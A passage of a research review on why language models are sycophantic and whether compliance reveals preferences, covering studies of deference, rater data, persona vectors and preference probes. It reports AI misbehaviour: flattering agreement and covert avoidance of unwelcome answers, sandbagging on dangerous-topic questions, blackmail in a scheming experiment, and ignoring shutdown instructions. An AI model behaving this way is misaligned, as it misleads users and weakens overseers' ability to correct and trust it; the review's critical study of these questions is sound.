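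We would not expect a model that mainly wanted to please the user to do this. Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases. This test is less decisive than it looks, because the models also learned that their score depended only on being correct, which gave them a reason not to please anyone. The user's advantage over the neutral third party remains unexplained. It could be a small preference for the user's side, or the models may assume that someone asking a question knows something about it.

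Sycophancy and open-mindedness also went together. Opus 5 adopted the user's answers much less often than Sonnet 5, but it adopted only 27% of answers from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Within a single model, prompts meant to reduce sycophancy also made it less willing to accept reliable corrections. Shapira and colleagues then removed a tiny set of the weights that supported sycophancy in open-weight models. The models deferred less to users and their other abilities stayed largely intact, but they also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

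The smaller models in Yao and colleagues' study fit the evidence explanation less well. They gave a professor more weight than an unreliable stranger, as a sensible reader would. But a user's insistence ("I insist the answer is B"), which adds no evidence, generally swayed them more than the professor did.

The explanation fits the results least well in conversation. When the user named an alternative after the model had answered, every post-trained version of OLMo 2 dropped even the answers it had been most certain of. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B dropped nearly all of their most certain answers. Among the released models, certainty made much difference only for Qwen2.5 7B, which dropped about a quarter of its most certain answers. Yao and colleagues call this switching compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would have kept its certain answers more often than its doubtful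 ones.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division inside three small models. A user's stated opinion affects the model's processing before the model has retrieved an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion begins to have an effect around layer 12 of 32, while the probabilities of the right and wrong answers separate only after layer 16. This order doesn't fit the idea that the model first settles on the truth and then hides it to please the user. A bare "Are you sure?" works through different components, which suppress the answer the model has already given. That is closer to giving in to pressure, though it still doesn't establish a motive.

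### What raters rewarded

The base models that Yao and colleagues tested already gave weight to claims in the prompt and ranked the sources much as their released versions did, so this behavior can't have come from raters. But the three base models that could be tested in conversation largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while every post-trained version changed its answers more often than its base. Post-training therefore seems to have added this form of sycophancy.

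Sycophancy need not have come from raters' preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in to users' objections most often after training on sample dialogues, and later preference training made it somewhat firmer. In the OLMo 2 family, giving in became more common at every training stage. Sample dialogues may contain many assistants who apologise and revise their answers when a user objects.

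*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that training on examples substantially changed the internal patterns associated with sycophancy, while reward training mostly changed how much the model used patterns it already had.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta studied the raters directly, using three public sets of human votes. They had a language model score each reply from 0, for a strong challenge to the user, to 6, for explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

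| Source of votes | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies being compared were most often equally agreeable. Raters in HH-RLHF favoured agreement mainly when the user was right. Only Arena voters, who were judging replies to their own messages, strongly favoured agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. They add that a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims might still learn to agree in general.

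A weak preference in the votes could also have a large effect on the model. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, odds of about 1.4 to 1. In the reward-training formula, a β of 0.1 would raise those odds to the tenth power, making the agreeable reply about 35 times more likely relative to the other. Although real training stops well short of this, and some agreeable replies probably won because they were better in other ways, the gap in the votes is a poor guide to how strong the tendency is in the model.

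Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

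### A deferential character

A chatbot's default persona may simply be deferential. To test this, Kelkar and colleagues used role vectors, lists of numbers that capture how a model's internal activity changes when it plays a role other than its usual assistant. Adding a role's vector to that activity makes the model behave more like the role. The vectors for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate reduced sycophancy in Gemma on average 68% as much as a vector built specifically for that purpose, and 98% as much in Qwen.

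If deference belongs to the character, pushing Gemma the other way, towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator, should have made it agree more, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Qwen already agreed so often that it had little room to agree more. Random lists of numbers also made Qwen less sycophantic, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

Other evidence suggests that the character matters. Kelkar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shah and colleagues that found correlations of up to 0.87 between a persona's agreeableness and its sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation was with a different user, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. A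 more personal setting may bring out a friendlier character, but it might equally give the model more clues about what the user wants to hear, so this result doesn't distinguish a deferential character from a wish to please.

Each explanation seems to fit some of the evidence. Weighing claims as evidence explains much of how models respond to a wrong suggestion in a single prompt, and post-training explains much of why they give in afterwards. The frequency argument's conclusion, that models prefer agreement for its own sake, has the least direct support, though no one has ruled it out.

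### Avoiding unwelcome answers

A model that could choose its questions might avoid ones where it would have to disappoint someone. In the 20-model study, Wang and colleagues estimated that a question scored 310 Elo points lower if the asker was likely to find an honest answer unwelcome. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise equal one only about 14% of the time. They call this covert sycophancy. On their reading, models no longer gush over their users, but the tendency that training on human feedback created may persist in a hidden form that developers will find harder to train away.

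Caution about harm could also explain the avoidance, since a blunt answer about an illness or a failing marriage can hurt. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of harm separately, so harm as they measured it does not account for the 310. But this separation depends on the accuracy of the models' labels. Agreement between labels was 0.57 across all 15 features together (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and ranged from 0.30 to 0.82 on single features. If the harm labels contain many errors, some of the effect of harm will be attributed to related features, such as unwelcome answers.

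The feature's name may have added to the confusion. The labelling prompt called it "honesty tension", and Wang and colleagues renamed it "uncomfortable truth" in the paper. A model could reasonably apply the original label to a question where honesty conflicts with safety, even if the asker would welcome the answer, though the prompt also defined the feature.

Wang and colleagues' main estimates use each model's own labels. Using these instead of the majority's labels made the most difference for obscene questions and unwelcome truths. They say this supports their reading, because a model avoids the questions it finds uncomfortable itself, even where other models disagree. But the same pattern would appear if a model tended to apply the label to questions it would avoid for some other reason.

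The models preferred questions with a distressed tone, which counts against a general reluctance to deal with upset people. An aversion to giving bad news would also differ from ordinary sycophancy. A doctor may much prefer to deliver good results and still report bad ones accurately, and the models' choices don't show whether they are less truthful when a user asks them an unwelcome question directly.

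A researcher could test Wang and colleagues' interpretation by removing the person who might be disappointed. "Will my first novel find a publisher?" and "Do most first novels find a publisher?" have similar honest answers, but only the first asker has a book at stake. If models avoided both questions equally, they would be avoiding the subject itself. Covert sycophancy would be a much better description if they avoided only the first.

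## Whether instructed behaviour reveals a held preference

Sometimes a user tells a chatbot to agree with everything she says. If the chatbot complies, someone might conclude that it prefers agreeing, because it could have refused or answered candidly.

This argument takes from Samuelson the idea that a choice is informative only if the chooser could have done otherwise. But if the user then tells the chatbot to dispute everything she says, and it does, the same reasoning leads to the contradictory conclusion that it prefers disputing to agreeing. The contradiction disappears if the instruction counts as part of the option. The chatbot then chose "agree when told to" over "ignore the user", which reveals little about its attitude to agreement. Similarly, a waiter who brings soup to a table that ordered soup could have brought salad, but his choice doesn't show which he would rather eat.

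### What compliance shows by itself

A model that follows an instruction shows at least that it can follow it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on scheming, distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to attempt. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend a model to have. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. It did so, although it answered correctly under other instructions, and the experimenters warned governments that models might hide their abilities. Summerfield and colleagues object that a much less worrying hypothesis explains the result equally well, namely that models tend to do what they are told.

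Evidence of ability can still serve as a control. Slama and colleagues asked their five models to rank donation recipients alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. This shows that the models could carry out a ranking task, not that they like alphabetical order. Their preference rankings were also unrelated to the alphabetical ones, so alphabetical order doesn't explain those preferences.

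A model might instead have a general preference for following instructions. This would explain why it argues for a tax cut in one conversation and against it in the next. Developers also have an obvious reason to train models to follow instructions. But a preference for following instructions doesn't reveal any preference about tax cuts. A model with no other preference would comply equally often whatever the content of the instructions, as long as the tasks were equally easy.

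If the instruction assigns a persona, the preference may belong to the persona. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can improvise convincingly as a gangster. His performance doesn't show what he wants or how he will behave after the play. The comparison is imperfect because we can observe an actor offstage, whereas a model that stops playing a gangster usually goes back to playing a helpful assistant.

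A single act of compliance may reveal nothing about the model's attitude to the content. Researchers may be able to learn about that attitude only by comparing how often the model complies with different instructions.

### The compliance gap

Suppose a researcher asks a model for 100 essays in favour of rent control and 100 against it, each in a new conversation. It writes 99 of the essays in favour as requested. It writes 80 of the essays against, and argues for rent control in the other 20. The model complies with 89.5% of the requests, so it has a strong tendency to follow instructions. The 19-point gap suggests that it also leans towards rent control.

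The researcher can separate the two influences with log-odds, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Let d be the model's lean towards rent control and m the strength of the instruction, which pushes towards whichever side the researcher asked for. The log-odds of an essay in favour are then

d + m = ln(99 / 1) ≈ 4.60 when she asks for one in favour, and

d − m = ln(20 / 80) ≈ −1.39 when she asks for one against.

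Solving these gives d ≈ 1.60 and m ≈ 2.99. The instruction is nearly twice as strong as the lean, so the model usually complies. If it had complied 95% of the time in both cases, d would be zero.

If the calculation is right, a model that is not told which side to take (m = 0) should argue for rent control about 83% of the time. The researcher can test this by asking the model for essays on whichever side it chooses. If only half of these essays favour rent control, the gap probably had some other cause.

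A gap between the two sides could reflect skill. A model that knows more arguments for rent control might drift towards them without favouring that side, which the researcher could check by asking it to list arguments for each. A model that argues more readily that the Earth is round than that it is flat may care about truth, or have learned to avoid false claims, without preferring that the Earth be round. Chance can also produce a gap in a small sample. With ten essays on each side, ten successes against eight would be weak evidence of a real difference.

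The test can also miss a real preference. If the instructions are strong enough that the model follows both every time, the gap is zero even if the model has a lean. A weaker prompt, such as "you might consider arguing against rent control", could reveal the lean by reducing m. The model might also comply with both requests but argue one side better, so the researcher could have judges compare the quality of the essays, as Zhou and Ackerman did.

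Slama and colleagues found that models needed more attempts to recommend recipients they ranked low, which is close to a compliance gap. None of the prompts told the models to act on their preferences. The researchers point out that earlier studies often told models how to behave, and so could not separate preferences from the ability to follow instructions.

### Cues that work like instructions

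A prompt can influence a model without giving it an explicit order. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne described a similar problem in experiments on people, where participants can infer from cues what the researcher expects to find. He called these cues demand characteristics. Participants who notice them may behave as expected, and the researcher may mistake their cooperation for something they would do anyway.

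Summerfield and colleagues describe similar mistakes in research on animals. In the early 20th century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof, but his trainer was unknowingly signalling when to respond. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. When he studied recordings of the sessions, he found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

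Some experiments on scheming contain strong cues too. In one, a model working for a fictional company learns that an employee who might block its goal is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails the employee. The researchers acknowledged that the scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that such a result shows a model can produce blackmail, but is little evidence of how often it would do so in less contrived situations.

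Other experiments give a model conflicting instructions, such as to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down. If the model sometimes keeps answering, readers may infer that it wants to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying a harmless version, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. The model might waver in the same way, which nobody would find alarming.

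The dessert experiment could serve as the comparison condition in a compliance-gap test. If models ignored the shutdown instruction more often than an equally forceful instruction about dessert, this would be some evidence that shutdown itself mattered to them. If they ignored both equally often, the simpler explanation would be that they handle conflicting instructions inconsistently. Summerfield and colleagues claim only that the evidence available in mid-2025 was too weak to settle whether models can scheme.

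### Partial compliance in medical decisions

Models can follow some instructions to varying degrees, which lets researchers measure how much a model's behaviour changes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four diagnosis tasks, including diabetes and heart disease. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of illness. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers used these answers to infer how much weight the model gave each kind of mistake.

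If the model can't defer, the reasoning is simple. Let q be the probability of illness, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Diagnosing illness has the lower expected cost when

(1 − q) × F < q × M, or q > 1 / (1 + M / F).

If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose illness whenever its probability exceeds 20%. A model that does so only above 33% is acting as if a miss were only twice as bad.

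Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use and inferred the costs again from their new decisions. They measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so a model that moved from a ratio of one to a ratio of two would be halfway to a target of four.

The models usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, while Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often, but moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. DeepSeek R1 moved the wrong way most often.

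A model would fall short of the target if its own preference pulled against the instruction, as d does in the rent-control example. But such a preference wouldn't explain overshooting or moving the wrong way, so some models may be bad at applying numerical costs. A researcher could test for a preference by giving each model targets above and below its original ratio. A model that cares a lot about catching illness should be better at following an instruction to give missed cases more weight than an instruction to give them less.

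The models' descriptions of their own priorities did not match their decisions well. The cost ratios they reported matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the ratios that Yamin and colleagues inferred matched 61% to 82%. The comparison favours the inferred ratios because they were fitted to those same decisions, but a reported ratio that matches only 24% of a model's decisions is still a bad description of them.

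Information changed the models' apparent preferences too. When Yamin and colleagues included the true probability of illness in the prompt, the models deferred less, as if they had come to dislike deferring more. Predictions of how much this information would help each model, assuming its preferences stayed the same, had a slight negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). When the researchers allowed the preferences to change, the correlation rose to 0.75. An observer who saw only the decisions might think someone had told the models to dislike deferring.

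### Sharing money and trading currency

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) examined whether ten open-weight models were consistently generous. The models played a version of the dictator game in which one player offers another a share of a pot and keeps everything if the other refuses, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. Most models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

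Cook and colleagues described these choices with a standard formula for dislike of inequality. If the player offers a share p, the value of the result is

(1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0),

where α measures dislike of getting more than the other player and β dislike of getting less. Below an even split, giving away another 1% of the pot costs the player 1% but narrows the gap between the players by 2%. A player therefore prefers an even split if α is above 0.5, and prefers to give nothing if it is below 0.5. The estimates imply an α of about 0.17 for Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the other models with estimates. A review of experiments on people put the figure at about 0.42. On these numbers, most of the models look more averse to inequality than people do.

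However, their generosity depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering almost nothing when it advised the player, but its offers were 43 percentage points higher when it took the player's role in a game described in the third person. Llama 4 Scout's offers changed by a similar amount.

Personas had less effect on most models. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, described by details such as personality, occupation and education. Differences between personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models compared. A persona could change a model's explanation without changing its choice much. Playing an accountant called Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and cited its "professional values" as the reason.

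Cook and colleagues then rewrote the game as a currency trade, in which a trader decides what discount to offer a buyer. As before, the trader earns the most by offering no discount. The models' offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models reached it.

Part of the reason may be that the models no longer recognised a famous experiment. In the original game, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by citing research on which offers people accept. That research was irrelevant, because the player making the offer keeps the whole pot if the other player refuses. The model may have been applying findings from the better-known ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing after a refusal.

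But the new story may also have changed what the models were choosing. Giving a stranger half of a shared pot is an act of fairness, whereas few people would expect a trader to give an institutional buyer a discount just to be fair. People also share less when the recipient is more distant or anonymous. Under Thoma's theory, a chooser can treat the two offers as different options, so a model could consistently prefer equal splits in one situation and profit in the other. The results count against a general preference for equal splits, but they don't show that the models have no preferences about fairness.

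Cook and colleagues also changed the offers with a vector similar to Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors, based on the difference between telling a model to be rational and telling it to be fair. Adding the vector moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. But because the vector came from two instructions, it might work by making the model behave as if it had received one of them.

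### A preference vector inside the model

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, avoided this problem by starting from choices that models made without a persona prompt. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had them choose which to complete. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they converted the choices into scores and trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's internal activity. The probe multiplies each number in that activity by a weight and adds up the results. Gilg and colleagues call the list of weights a preference vector.

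The probe's predictions for tasks it had not seen correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's scores and 0.94 with Qwen's. For topics left out of its training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe that used a separate program's representation of the task text was less accurate, so the preference vector probably captures more than the subject of the task.

Gilg and colleagues then used the vector to change Gemma's choices. They added it to the model's internal activity for one task's words and subtracted it from the activity for the other's. The probability of choosing a given task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the strength and direction of the change. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The same method did not produce a similar swing in Qwen, so the evidence that the vector controls choices comes from only one of the two models.

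In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues used a prompt to give the model the persona of Damien Kross, an evil character who enjoys other people's suffering. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each and supplied replies that fulfilled them. With no persona prompt, Gemma's probe scored the harmful exchanges 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. With the Kross prompt, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The probe based only on text still scored them lower.

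The reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only when Gilg and colleagues measured activity at the end of the supplied reply. In Qwen, and in Gemma before the reply, the difference between harmful and harmless exchanges shrank but did not reverse. The result is therefore good evidence that a persona can change how a model represents a task's value, but weaker evidence that it can reverse that representation.

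Gilg and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the vector measures obedience to the persona prompt. They could make Kross choose a harmless task by adding the vector to that task's words, whereas strengthening a vector for obedience should have pushed Kross towards harmful tasks. They also tried prompts with conflicting preferences, such as one saying that the model loved cheese but found maths tedious, followed by a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't settle how attractive the problem should be, but changes in the probe's ratings closely followed changes in the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88. Gilg and colleagues accept that these tests don't rule out every explanation based on instructions. For example, the vector might mark a task as the one to do next, whether or not the model values it.

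Personas seem to share some of the model's internal representation of preferences. Gilg and colleagues compared seven personas, including the default assistant, a mathematician, a slacker and Kross. Kross's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. Yet when the probe trained on the assistant was applied to the model's activity as it played Kross, its predictions correlated at 0.24 with Kross's preferences. In all 42 pairings, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences better than assuming that the two had the same preferences.

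Some people think of personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent had its own preferences, they might show up in the probes' errors, whichever persona was active. Gilg and colleagues found no clear preference common to all personas. The errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona the probe had been trained on. After they allowed for this, the remaining errors resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's. But they compared the errors only with the preferences of their seven personas, so they could have missed an underlying agent with different preferences.

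Whether personas share a representation of preferences may also depend on how the model acquires them. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be sadistic, instead of prompting it to be, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. The sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Training can install new preferences, as the risk-attitude experiment showed, and here the new preferences seem to have used largely separate representations. By contrast, a probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B did transfer to 11 versions of that model trained to have different characters. Because the models differ, it is hard to say when to expect sharing.

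These results bear on the compliance argument because they suggest that an instruction to play a character can change how the model ranks tasks as well as what it says. Gemma's behaviour as Kross is evidence of its preferences in that role, but poor evidence of its preferences as an assistant.

### Values that persona prompts barely move

Persona prompts don't always have such strong effects. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave two questionnaires about values to seven models, all since replaced by newer ones. The models answered each questionnaire as 200 randomly generated people who differed in characteristics such as age, country, income and religion. On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single option of a six-point scale.

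Answers about some values varied much less than answers about others. Lee and colleagues used an index that is 0 if answers are spread evenly over the six options and 1 if they are all the same. It averaged 0.46 for questions about harm and 0.50 for fairness, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty, authority and purity. A persona's religion strongly affected answers about tradition in the models where they could test this. The average score was 2.48 for personas with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christian personas.

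Lee and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence of stable values in the models. But many people of every age, income and religion would presumably agree that hurting a defenceless animal is wrong, so a model that accurately imitated them would give similar answers whatever its own values. Lee and colleagues had no matching human answers, so they couldn't tell whether the models' answers varied less than people's do.

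The order of the questions also affected the scores. When Lee and colleagues randomised it, the score for harm relative to other values fell from 0.60 to 0.14, and purity replaced harm as the highest of the five. They still describe the overall orientation as stable, but question order is unrelated to values, and changing it had a large effect.

These results may differ from Gilg and colleagues' mainly because of what the prompts specified. Telling a model that it is a divorced farm manager from Macao gives little indication of whether it minds cruelty, whereas the Kross prompt states that it enjoys cruelty. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) supports this explanation. Standard prompts did not produce a population of humanlike personas, but prompts to answer as someone who emphasised a particular value produced patterns of answers that closely resembled people's. Cook and colleagues'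 personas had detailed biographies but no instruction about how much to share, which could explain why most models' offers hardly changed.

A default can also return as a conversation gets longer. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) found that models' expressed values drifted from the persona in the prompt towards a more neutral profile. This might mean that the instruction lost influence while the model's own lean stayed the same, which would correspond to a smaller m and an unchanged d in the rent-control example. To test this, a researcher could compare the values a model expresses at the end of a long conversation with those it expresses without a persona.
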